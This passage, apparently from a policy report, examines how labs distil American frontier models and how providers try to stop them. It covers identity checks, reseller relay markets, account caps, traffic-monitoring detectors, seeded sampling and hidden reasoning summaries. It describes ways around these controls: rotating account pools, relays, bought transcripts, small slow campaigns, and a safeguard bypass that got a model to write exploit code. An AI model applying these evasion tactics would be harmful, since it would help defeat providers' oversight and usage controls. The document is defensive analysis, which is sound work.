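Z.ai's account does not rule out distillation. Another model's outputs are most useful in post-training, so a company that "scaled post-training" may have done so partly by using a rival's outputs. A distiller can't copy the infrastructure for reinforcement learning, but it can use a teacher model to supply the tasks and grades. The agencies' claim about GPT-5.5 data concerns the same company Lambert describes. Lambert thinks Chinese laboratories could use newly published methods at scale to extract hidden reasoning traces, and he wonders why American companies have been slow to block those methods.

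Lambert makes a good case that Z.ai needed much more than the outputs of American models. Neither he nor the agencies show how GLM-5.3 would have turned out without those outputs. The insiders' view that distillation is one factor among several is easier to defend on the published evidence than the official's claim that it is the main one, because it fits both the traces of copying and the signs of independent work.

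### The company that reportedly abstained

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, provides a partial comparison. In 2023 its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred the company's researchers from distilling rival models and accepted slower progress as a result. *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to the technology publication *The Information*. Neither Anthropic nor the agencies have accused ByteDance, and several smaller Chinese companies that Anthropic did accuse have overtaken ByteDance's models.

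ByteDance is one of the richest technology companies in China, so if distillation made no difference, one would expect it to keep up with start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax. Zhang imposed the ban well before American threats of sanctions gave Chinese companies a political reason to abstain, which makes it less likely that the story was invented later for Washington's benefit. If he did expect ByteDance to fall behind as a result, he evidently thought distillation helped considerably.

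The comparison has several weaknesses. The ban is known only from a press report, and outsiders can't tell how strictly researchers obeyed it. ByteDance may also have copied without being accused. Stan calls it the one major Chinese laboratory that Anthropic has not accused, but Anthropic has not publicly accused Tencent, another large developer. The ban also can't keep out all American outputs, because the web pages that every developer collects include answers written by American models.

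ByteDance also differs from its rivals in its products, its staff and the skills it chooses to train, and any of these could explain why it fell behind. Its experience is some evidence that distillation speeds a developer up. But one company is too few to estimate how many months distillation saves, and nobody has confirmed that ByteDance avoided it.

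## Can identity checks keep a well-funded competitor out?

None of the six developers that the US agencies accuse should have been able to use Claude. Anthropic does not sell access in China, and *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's API is closed to users there too. If the accusations are true, the copying happened despite these rules. Most identity checks reveal only who opened the account, so stricter checks would have prevented the copying only if they showed the provider who ends up with the answers.

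### What each check establishes

A provider can ask a new customer for an identity document and a live photograph, check the payment card, look up a company in an official register, and estimate a location from the connecting computer's IP address.

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity document | a government issued it to a named person | whether that person will use the account |
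| Live selfie | the document's holder took part in the check | whose requests the account sends afterwards |
| Payment method | a bank or card company accepts the payer | who pays the payer back |
| Company registration | a company of that name exists | what it does with the outputs, and for whom |
| Company ownership | who holds the shares on record | who controls the company by other means, and who its customers are |
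| Location | where the connection reaches the provider from | where the request began |

An identity check links an account to a person or company at the time of the check. A competitor that wants a model's outputs to train its own model can get them from any verified account holder willing to copy the text and pass it on. The provider's best hope is to notice unusually heavy use.

### The rules in force

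The oldest barrier is the regional ban. Qian (2026) reports in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that customers need a phone number, a credit card from outside China and a matching billing address to register for Claude. She suspects that many Chinese users get past these requirements, and notes that Singapore had the world's highest Claude use per head in April 2026. Singapore also hosts many regional head offices, so its ranking is only weak evidence that Chinese users are evading the ban.

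In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies from using Claude, wherever they operate, if firms headquartered in an unsupported region own more than 50 percent of them, directly or indirectly (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). Anthropic explained that Chinese companies had kept using its services through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere, and it named distillation among the risks.

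Ownership is hard to check. A Singapore company whose only shareholder is another Singapore company can look locally owned even if the second company has a foreign owner. In the late August 2026 version of *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic asks an organization for its legal name, address and registration number, plus a photo ID and possibly a selfie from the person acting for it. It does not ask who owns the organization. Anthropic may research owners by other means, but an applicant can fill in the form truthfully without disclosing the owners, and the ownership rule depends on that information.

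OpenAI began verifying API customers in April 2025. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reports that an organization had to supply a government ID from a supported country to access the advanced models, and that each ID could verify only one organization every 90 days. In June 2026, Huxiu's *AI巨头收紧身份验证* (2026) still described the 90-day rule and said it had undermined the business of hoarding accounts for resale.

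By August OpenAI had dropped the wording that let one person verify an organization every 90 days, or about four a year. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now says that an individual can verify only one account or organization, and it gives no date after which they may verify another. OpenAI may also compare a business's details with official registers or tax records. But it requires these checks only for certain products and models, and a customer who fails them keeps whatever access they already had.

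Anthropic's document checks are selective too. Qian dates the first checks to April 2026, when they applied to users whose activity had raised a flag or who wanted particular features. Under a privacy policy that took effect on July 8, Anthropic may ask users to prove their age or identity in certain situations. Huxiu noted in June that business customers were exempt from that policy for the time being. By late August, Anthropic was also introducing business verification, but only "for a few use cases".

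### Resellers, clouds and shared subscriptions

A distiller can get a model's outputs without being the provider's customer. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe Chinese developers sending some requests directly to a provider's API and others through cloud companies that also offer its models. Other requests go through aggregators, services that put many companies' models behind a single interface and automatically obscure data about the user. Transfer stations exist to get around the regional bans. Developers also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among a team. The agencies write that when a provider blocks one of these routes, the distillers' systems automatically switch to another.

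Most cloud companies and aggregators are legitimate businesses, and Anthropic sells Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But the intermediary knows the user better than the provider does, so even a provider with strict checks depends on the checks done by the least careful company that resells its model.

Banning accounts does no lasting damage to the resale trade, because almost nobody runs all of it. Qian describes separate businesses that supply accounts, relay requests and sell to final customers. When a provider bans an account, the suppliers and customers remain, and a replacement can be running within hours. Anthropic spokesman Michael Aciman says in *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* that the company keeps developing its detection systems and has worked to disrupt the proxy networks.

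A transfer station's customers include students, professors, hobbyists and ordinary software companies, so a distiller's requests are mixed in with many others. The operator can also keep a copy of every request and answer it relays. Some Chinese developers have said that operators profit mainly from these logs. The claim circulates openly, but nobody has verified that operators sell the logs systematically. Several collections of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning, of unclear origin, are available on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If the trade in logs is real, a distiller can buy Claude's outputs without sending Claude a request, and no identity check would prevent the purchase.

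### What resold access costs

Nobody has a good count of the transfer stations. Markovic's *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (2026) gives a different number in its summary, "over 10,800". According to an occupant cited in The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, six of the roughly 30 tenants in one ordinary Beijing office building were selling access to American models in October 2026, four months after Huxiu had declared the trade over. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) reports that cryptocurrency helps sustain the market, though Chainalysis has an interest in that finding because it sells software for tracing such payments.

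Prices are easier to observe. Qian found transfer stations charging about one yuan, or roughly 14 US cents, for a dollar's worth of tokens, and puts the usual discount at 70 to 90 percent. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) tracked 49 sellers, and the ten cheapest had median discounts between 94.1 and 97.8 percent. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or less than two cents per dollar of credit.

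Resellers sell banned access to AI models for less than legal access costs, though one would expect a ban to raise the price, as it does with drugs or smuggled cigarettes. The 64 billion tokens would cost between $96,000 and $288,000 at Qian's discounts, compared with $960,000 at Claude Sonnet 4.6's list price. This is partly because some resellers pay little or nothing for their access, by sharing out flat-rate subscriptions, using up free credits or paying with stolen cards.

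Some resellers also supply a different model from the one they advertise. Zhang and colleagues identified 17 unofficial services whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 academic papers. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of them, and four had closed by the time the researchers finished writing. The researchers tested three of the services in depth. They sent prompts designed to reveal which model was answering, and 11 of the 24 model connections they tried failed. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8 percent through Google's own API and about 37 percent through the three resellers.

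A distiller who trains on such material may be copying a weaker model than the one it paid for. This wastes money, but a well-funded laboratory can afford it. If it bought at an 80 percent discount and had to throw away half, it would still pay only 40 percent of the list price for the genuine half. Its staff can also test samples before buying in quantity. The agencies report that Chinese developers already use elaborate quality checks to spot answers that a provider has tampered with. Zhang and colleagues did not test any Claude models, so their failure rate may not apply to those models, which distillers seem to want most.

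### The order of June 12, 2026

In June 2026 the US government unintentionally tested how much an AI provider knows about its users. Anthropic had released two versions of a new model on June 9. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of cyberdefence partners. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied inside and outside the United States and covered the company's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

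Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. It explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Documents already on file would not have been enough, because Anthropic and OpenAI both accept driver's licences, which generally do not state citizenship. Business accounts are harder still to check, because a provider cannot tell employees' nationalities from a company's registration number.

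The stated reason for the order was a way around Fable 5's safeguards, not distillation. Researchers at Amazon had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury secretary about the findings. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said the White House had asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities.

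The government soon lifted its restrictions. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that on June 26 it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On June 30, after 18 days, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter quoted by Cyber Security News (2026) that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Anthropic mentions no new way of checking nationality in its account.

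The order required Anthropic to separate Americans from the rest of the world within hours. A defence against distillation would demand less, because a ban on Chinese AI developers affects far fewer customers and a provider with several months could collect passports. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need nationality-based controls. But a reseller may well hold an acceptable passport, and checking it would not identify the reseller's customers.

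According to the agencies, Moonshot used Fable 5 outputs to help train Kimi K3. The shutdown left the company only about 19 days to collect them. If the agencies are right, Moonshot collected them from a provider that bans Chinese users, excludes Chinese-owned companies and had already begun to check documents.

### The experience of banks

Banks have checked their customers for decades, and governments fine them heavily for failing to do so. Their checks also go deeper than Anthropic's. Under a US rule that took effect in 2018, a bank had to identify anyone who owned at least 25 percent of a company opening an account, half of Anthropic's threshold. Banks also ask where money comes from and report suspicious transfers to the authorities.

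The measured results of anti-laundering checks are poor. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that governments seized or froze less than 1 percent of the criminal money passing through the financial system, and probably about 0.2 percent. Ronald Pol, in a 2020 article in *Policy Design and Practice*, put the effect of anti-laundering policy on criminal finances at less than 0.1 percent, and found that banks and other businesses spent more than a hundred times as much on compliance as governments recovered. These percentages rest on rough estimates of how much criminal money exists, and they leave out the laundering that the checks deterred, which nobody can count.

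For *Global Shell Games*, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and J.C. Sharman posed as customers and emailed more than 3,700 firms around the world that set up companies for others. International rules required these firms to establish who their customers were. Yet in 48 percent of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent it asked for none. An AI provider that accepts a company's registration number is relying partly on checks like these.

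AI providers have an easier task than banks in one respect, because a distiller who wants the strongest models has only a few companies to copy from, and those companies can share information, whereas a launderer can choose among thousands of banks. Their task is harder in that they can't take back their answers if they discover a distiller late, while a bank can still freeze whatever remains in a launderer's account.

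### What honest users pay

Identity checks require people to hand over documents that criminals want. Anthropic uses an outside company, Persona, which holds the ID images and selfies. Anthropic says it does not copy them to its own systems or train models on them, though it can view them when a user appeals. Documents held by a contractor can still be stolen. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that intruders might have seen the identity documents of about 70,000 users through an outside supplier.

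The checks also turn away people who have done nothing wrong. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained that Persona had accepted their ID but OpenAI had refused access without giving a reason or allowing another attempt. Under OpenAI's current rules, staff cannot manually overturn a result. Chinese academics face a broader exclusion, and many have turned to resellers. Zhang and colleagues found 92 research projects using commercial models in papers from two leading conferences, and 21 of those projects had gone through an unofficial service. Some of those papers may report results for one model that actually came from another.

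Providers lose sales as well. When Anthropic introduced the ownership rule, one of its executives told the *Financial Times* that it would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, a remark also reported in Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). Anthropic's sales were then running at about $5 billion a year, so the loss would be several percent. The June shutdown also disrupted customers' work. The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies had lost access overnight in the middle of vital research.

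### Which distillers the checks stop

Identity checks stop a Chinese-owned company that wants a contract in its own name, with an invoice and guaranteed service, and won't lie to get one. They probably also deter some companies with customers or investors abroad, which would lose more from a scandal over false accounts than they would gain from the data. They do very little against someone who needs only a thousand traces, because one account can supply them.

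For a rich competitor that has decided to copy anyway, identity checks amount to an extra cost per account. As a rough estimate, suppose a provider verified everyone, so that each account needed a different living person, and each person's cooperation cost $30. Qian reports that iris scans made for Worldcoin, a project that registers people by their eyes, sold for less than that on the black market, though a document and a live selfie might cost more. Identity checks would then have added about $750,000 to the cost of the almost 25,000 accounts that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba's operators. By comparison, at 4,000 tokens per exchange, the accounts' 28.8 million exchanges would have cost about $1.7 million at Sonnet 4.6's list price. The added cost would have been noticeable, but far too small to stop a company of Alibaba's size.

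Those accounts averaged about 1,150 exchanges each. If Anthropic had closed each one after 100 exchanges, the same campaign would have needed 288,000 people, at a cost of $8.6 million. Alibaba could still pay that, but recruiting 288,000 people in six weeks would be very hard, especially without being noticed. The cost of an identity check to a distiller therefore depends mostly on how soon the provider notices what an account is doing.

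## Can usage limits and traffic monitoring catch large-scale copying?

A provider can cap each account's usage and search its traffic for accounts that seem to be run for the same customer. Caps alone do little against an organization that can open more accounts. Monitoring can expose large, hurried campaigns, but small ones are harder to detect, as are distillers who pass on other people's requests.

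### Limits on each account

Providers limit use mainly because they have a limited number of chips to run their models. API customers usually have limits on requests and tokens per minute, and sometimes per day, that rise with each spending tier. Subscriptions to chat and programming tools more often come with an allowance that refills every few hours or every week. The provider's software counts each account's use separately and refuses requests once the account reaches its limit, so a company can multiply its allowance by opening more accounts.

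The number of accounts a distiller needs is a matter of division:

$$\text{accounts needed} = \frac{\text{tokens wanted}}{\text{daily limit per account} \times \text{days available}}$$

The same rule works for exchanges. The campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba's operators lasted 45 days, so each of its almost 25,000 accounts averaged

$$\frac{28{,}800{,}000}{25{,}000 \times 45} \approx 26 \text{ exchanges a day.}$$

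An office worker who keeps a chatbot open all day could easily send as many. Each account's output would have cost about $69 over the period, assuming 4,000 tokens per exchange at Claude Sonnet 4.6's list price, and that isn't unusual spending either.

The table below shows how many accounts the same campaign would have needed under various caps, and how much work a programmer could have done under each. Programming agents such as Claude Code send a new request each time they read a file, change it or run a test. The last column assumes 50 requests per task.

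| Daily cap per account | Accounts needed for the campaign | Programming tasks per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exchanges | 640 | 20 |
| 100 exchanges | 6,400 | 2 |
| 26 exchanges | about 25,000 | about half of one |
| 10 exchanges | 64,000 | a fifth of one |

A cap of 100 would have made no difference, since the operators had almost four times as many accounts as they would have needed. A cap of 10 would have forced them to find another 39,000 accounts, costing about $1.2 million at $30 each. It would also have stopped a programmer's agent a fifth of the way into its first task. Customers notice when their allowance shrinks. TechRadar's *‘It is unacceptable’* reports that Google AI Ultra subscribers objected to a lower quota after a reset on December 1.

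Low caps for new accounts do less harm. An honest programmer waits for a higher cap only once, while a distiller has to start again after every ban. But some resellers use API keys stolen from legitimate companies, and those keys presumably have the companies' higher limits.

Some other campaigns send more requests through each account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives enough detail to calculate the daily use per account for several of them.

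| Campaign in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, April to June | 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 | about 850 |
| Z.ai, June | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi, March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 | about 13 |
| Moonshot, relayed customer requests | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | about 6 |

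The Z.ai figure holds only if its 273 accounts carried all the exchanges in that row. A cap of 100 exchanges per account per day would have raised the number of accounts Alibaba's operators needed at their peak from about 3,500 to 30,000, which is more than they are known to have had. The cap would not have affected Xiaomi or Moonshot.

### Signals that connect accounts

Accounts that work for the same customer tend to share traits that a provider can look for across all its traffic. The clearest is often the wording of their requests. In an example from Anthropic, a prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Such a request looks suspicious only when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of near-copies.

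Shared payment methods and synchronized timing can both link accounts. When many accounts send requests in step, a single program is probably dividing the work among them. A sudden move to a new model is also suspicious, because unrelated customers usually switch at different times, after testing their own software. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic within a day.

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to compare what subscribers use with what they pay. A flat monthly price works for the provider only if most subscribers leave part of their allowance unused. A team sharing one subscription, or a program running day and night, will use nearly all of it. The agencies also recommend watching for new accounts that go straight to maximum use and for traffic on the scale of a large company. Any of these signs can have an innocent explanation, such as a start-up launching a product, so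 several together are stronger evidence than one alone.

Anthropic uses such clues to trace accounts to an organization so it can act against them all together. Alibaba's software, for example, inserted the same prompt into every request. But even a large ban may only interrupt a campaign. When Anthropic closed one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba's operators quickly moved their traffic to a second pool, and some of those accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

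Transfer stations, which resell access to models, make it harder to tell who is distilling because they mix many customers' requests. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. But a provider that forbids resale can close all of a network's accounts without working out which of the network's customers were training a model.

### What companies can tell one another

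Each provider sees only the requests that reach its own models, and the NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese developers deliberately spread their campaigns across several providers and platforms. Anthropic says that before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai wrote cybersecurity exercises, had another American company's best model solve them, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions. Each company could therefore see only part of the process. Z.ai had first tried Claude Fable, but its employees switched because they judged the other two models' safeguards to be weaker.

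If one provider shares the payment details, network addresses or prompt templates behind a campaign, others can search their own records for them. Anthropic says it shares these kinds of details with other AI laboratories, cloud companies and the authorities. The three agencies recommend that aggregators also take part. The White House planned to give American AI companies its own information about foreign campaigns and help them coordinate, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. Resellers can replace an account within hours, so a list of banned accounts soon goes out of date. A prompt template built into a distiller's software probably remains useful for detection longer.

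### Why most flags could be wrong

Providers also use classifiers, programs that sort individual requests into suspicious and ordinary ones. Even a very accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the requests it flags if distillation is rare. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1 request in 10,000 is distillation, and that a classifier catches 90 percent of those requests while wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of honest ones. Out of a million requests, 100 are distillation and the classifier flags 90 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 honest requests. The share of flags that are correct is

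$$\frac{90}{90 + 1{,}000} \approx 8\%.$$

If 1 request in 100 were distillation, about 90 percent of the same classifier's flags would be correct. If distillation stayed at 1 request in 10,000 but the false-alarm rate fell to 0.01 percent, about 47 percent of the flags would be correct. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) puts the false-alarm rate of Anthropic's classifiers below 0.1 percent, but the share of their flags that are correct also depends on how common distillation is on Claude.

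False alarms are a nuisance for customers when the provider blocks requests automatically. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, a programmer whose agent sends 1,000 requests a day would have about one blocked by mistake each day. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic may charge for a blocked request even though the customer gets no answer.

### Evidence from many requests

A provider can avoid most of these mistakes by waiting for several flags before it acts. If an honest user sends 100 requests, each with a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of five or more flags is less than one in ten million, provided the errors are independent. If ten of the 100 requests were distillation, the classifier in the example would almost certainly flag at least five. In practice the errors are not independent, because someone whose job involves sending thousands of test questions to a model may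 trigger false alarms repeatedly.

Pooling can also work without a verdict on any single request. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compare batches of 1,500 questions with a provider's past traffic. Their software turns each question into a list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings get similar lists, and then calculates

$$\text{difference} = \bar{s}(\text{new}, \text{new}) + \bar{s}(\text{past}, \text{past}) - 2\,\bar{s}(\text{new}, \text{past}),$$

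where *s̄* is the average similarity between pairs of questions. If the new batch resembles past traffic, all three averages are about the same and the result is close to zero. If many of the new questions cluster around an unusual subject, they resemble one another more than they resemble past traffic, and the result rises.

Liu and colleagues set the alarm threshold using honest traffic alone, so they needed no examples of distillation. The method wrongly flagged 0.3 percent of honest batches. It caught every batch in which at least a quarter of the questions came from a distiller, 93.7 percent of batches in which a tenth did, and 59 percent of those in which a twentieth did. But the honest questions in each test mostly came from a single task, such as classifying news articles or film reviews, and real traffic is far more varied.

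Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tried the same kind of comparison on WildChat, a public log of people's conversations with ChatGPT. The comparison gave false alarms 11.6 percent of the time and caught a simulated campaign of mathematics questions in only 60 percent of weeks. Detection is hard because honest users also act alike. Students in a class may all ask about the same homework, and a company's software may send the same template from several accounts. A campaign stands out only if it is more distinctive than the most distinctive honest group that week.

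Khilar therefore built detectors that look for groups of accounts whose questions depart from normal traffic in the same direction. In the main test, 50 colluding accounts sent a total of about 1,640 questions a week, and none was busier than an ordinary account. After finalizing the detectors on earlier weeks of traffic, Khilar tested them on 17 later weeks. They caught campaigns that used a mathematics training set in 86 to 100 percent of weeks, depending on the detector, with false alarms about 2 percent of the time. In the earlier weeks, methods that judged each account separately had caught almost nothing. When campaigns mixed in ordinary questions, the most robust detector still caught them in 50 to 96 percent of weeks.

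These results are encouraging, but colluding accounts made up 14 to 50 percent of the accounts in each test. When they made up 2.5 percent or less, Khilar found no detector that caught them reliably without too many false alarms. On a service with 100,000 accounts, 50 colluders would be 0.05 percent. Honest groups running a standard mathematics test from three or ten accounts also set off one detector in about 80 percent of weeks, as often as distillers did. An alarm is therefore reason for a person to investigate, but not enough to justify a ban.

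Text analysis is more useful once a provider has some suspect accounts. Starting with 30 percent of a campaign's accounts, Khilar could find 96 to 100 percent of all the accounts in the campaign, but chose the alarm thresholds with hindsight and assumed the campaign's size was known. If a provider identifies a few hundred accounts through payment records, it might find many of the others by analyzing the text of their prompts.

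Evidence also builds up over time. Khilar applies a standard result from statistics:

$$\text{weeks to detection} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D}$$

Here *α* is the chance of a false alarm that the provider will accept, and *D* measures how much the weekly scores with a campaign differ from those without one. With *α* at 1 percent and *D* at 1, detection takes about five weeks on average. If the distiller imitates honest users well enough to reduce *D* to 0.1, detection takes about 46 weeks. Imitation only delays detection if some difference remains, but by then the distiller may have all the data it wanted. Detection also becomes much less reliable if distillation has contaminated the past traffic that the provider treats as normal.

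A provider can get more evidence by slowing a suspicious group of accounts at random times and checking whether their work moves to other accounts. In Khilar's simulations, this twelve-week test caught every campaign that reassigned its work, but it also flagged honest teams with backup accounts in 82 to 98 percent of trials.

### When the requests come from real users

Some distillers use questions written by other people. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded requests from Kimi's users to Claude, showed them Claude's answers, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Because real users wrote the requests, the wording may not reveal that anyone was collecting training data.

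Khilar proves a limit on how well any monitor can detect such cases from the questions alone. Suppose honest groups produce traffic indistinguishable from the relayed traffic in one week out of ten, and the provider accepts false alarms in one week out of a hundred. No monitor could then catch the relay in more than 10 percent of weeks, because catching it more often would also mean flagging the honest groups too often. Khilar did not simulate a relay, and a real one might still be detectable, for instance if it mixed many people's conversations in one account.

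Resale creates a similar difficulty. Anthropic reports that the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had obtained them from services that logged their users' exchanges with Claude. It also says that MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own resale service, which offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The provider can still use payment and network records to find the reseller, but it has no distillation requests to detect, because the requests come from the service's ordinary users.

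### Making extra accounts less useful

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that does not require the provider to identify anyone. A language model usually chooses each token at random, according to its calculated probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers. A starting number called a seed determines the random choices. Normally every request gets a fresh seed, so a distiller who asks similar questions from many accounts collects varied answers.

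Under lossless anti-distillation sampling, the provider sorts questions into groups by meaning and counts how many questions each account has asked in each group. Every account's first question in a group gets the same random seed, every account's second question gets another, and so on. Someone with one account gets a different seed each time, so their answers are as random as before. A distiller who asks the same question once from each of 50 accounts gets the same answer 50 times.

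If *K* accounts ask *T* questions each, the usual bound on the gap between a student's performance on its training data and on new data shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*KT*). If the questions fall into *N* groups, the corresponding part of the bound under the defence shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*NT*). For 25,000 accounts and 250 groups, that part is larger by a factor of √(25,000/250), or 10. The defence loses this advantage if the questions cover as many groups as the distiller has accounts.

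To test the method on language models, Diao and colleagues used a large Qwen model as the teacher and asked it each question in ten different wordings. They gave questions in the same group a shared seed 70 percent of the time, to allow for mistakes in sorting.

| Student and test | Before distillation | After ordinary distillation | After distillation under the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% |
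| DeepSeek-Math-7B, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, competition mathematics (MATH) | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, competition mathematics (MATH) | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, programming (HumanEval) | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

The students still made between 56 and 81 percent of their usual gains. The test also favoured the defence, because it asked each question in ten wordings and shared seeds exploit that kind of repetition. A distiller who asked thousands of unrelated questions once each would probably lose less. Diao and colleagues switched off the teacher's reasoning mode, so they did not measure the effect on reasoning traces. They acknowledge that a distiller who worked out the grouping could avoid some of the harm. Honest researchers who test a model from many accounts would also get less varied answers.

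### Small and patient campaigns

All these defences work best against copying that requires many exchanges. At 26 exchanges a day, one account could collect the thousand examples used for s1 in 39 days, and ten accounts could do it in four. A thousand questions would be too few to fill one of Liu and colleagues' batches. At the same daily rate, collecting a set as large as DeepSeek's 800,000 examples would take about 680 accounts over 45 days.

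Khilar tested how much less a distiller gains by avoiding detection. A small Qwen model that already had some mathematical skill gained 9.8 points on a school mathematics test from 100 questions and nothing more from 900. Questions that resembled ordinary users' worked just as well. A still smaller model that lacked the skill gained 7.5 points from 1,000 questions, 10.4 from 3,000 and 15.9 from 10,000. For that model, campaigns that escaped every detector produced at most 42 percent of the gain from an easily detected campaign of the same size. The experiment used only tiny models and one test, but the pattern matches the s1 results.

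Slow collection also delays a distiller who wants a lot of material. With 1,000 accounts at 26 exchanges a day, the 28.8 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba would have taken about three years, and the provider would have replaced the teacher model long before the end. A distiller can avoid the delay by choosing fewer and better questions. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains in programming, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) cites early evidence that newer methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. A 99 percent cut to 28.8 million exchanges would still leave 288,000, nearly twice as many as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February.

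## Can reasoning be hidden or altered so that it no longer teaches?

A distiller who stays below every usage limit still collects responses, so providers also control what those responses contain. They can hide the reasoning trace, which teaches a student model more than the answer alone, or change the text so that the student learns less from it. Hiding the trace affects honest customers fairly little, but it still leaves distillers plenty of useful training data. Changing the text enough to impair a student's learning has usually made the responses worse for customers too.

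### What customers still see

OpenAI has hidden the traces of its commercial reasoning models since it released the first, o1, in September 2024, citing user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the raw reasoning. Google and Anthropic were more open at first. A Gemini model supplied the traces used to train s1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet displayed its reasoning when it came out in February 2025. Both companies switched to summaries in May 2025, Anthropic with the release of Claude 4.

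DeepSeek returns R1's reasoning traces in full and could hardly hide them now that the weights are public. The same is true of other open-weight Chinese models, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2. American developers can therefore study the complete reasoning of many Chinese models, while Chinese developers get only summaries from the leading American ones.

In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found that Claude's summaries were the most concise of the three companies' and GPT-5 mini's were the wordiest. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) found that the median summary from GPT-5.4 mini, a small commercial model, was about 592 tokens long, roughly a quarter of the length of the hidden trace.

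*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) notes that many providers have also stopped returning the probabilities of individual tokens, and that Anthropic stopped letting customers write the opening words of Claude's answer, beginning with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The paper also cites a leak of Claude Code's source code, according to which Anthropic summarises the reasoning between the tool's actions.

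Apart from their use against distillation, summaries are quicker to deliver than full traces and reportedly keep models from revealing passwords and access keys they have memorised. But they make a model's work harder to check. Ding and colleagues found that only 18 percent of passages in the original traces had a similar passage in the summaries.

### Students trained on reconstructed reasoning

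Zhang and colleagues tested whether summaries protect a model's reasoning ability. They had a helper model write plausible reasoning that fitted GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries, then trained two small student models on it, a Llama with 8 billion parameters and a Qwen with 7 billion. They tried two helpers, one based on R1 and the other on a much weaker model with 1.5 billion parameters.

The table shows the students' scores on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and JEEBench, which is made up of physics, chemistry and mathematics questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam.

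| Training material | Llama, MATH500 | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (the student as released) | 42.1% | 71.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 13.0% | 68.4% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers | 16.4% | 19.8% | 1.6% |
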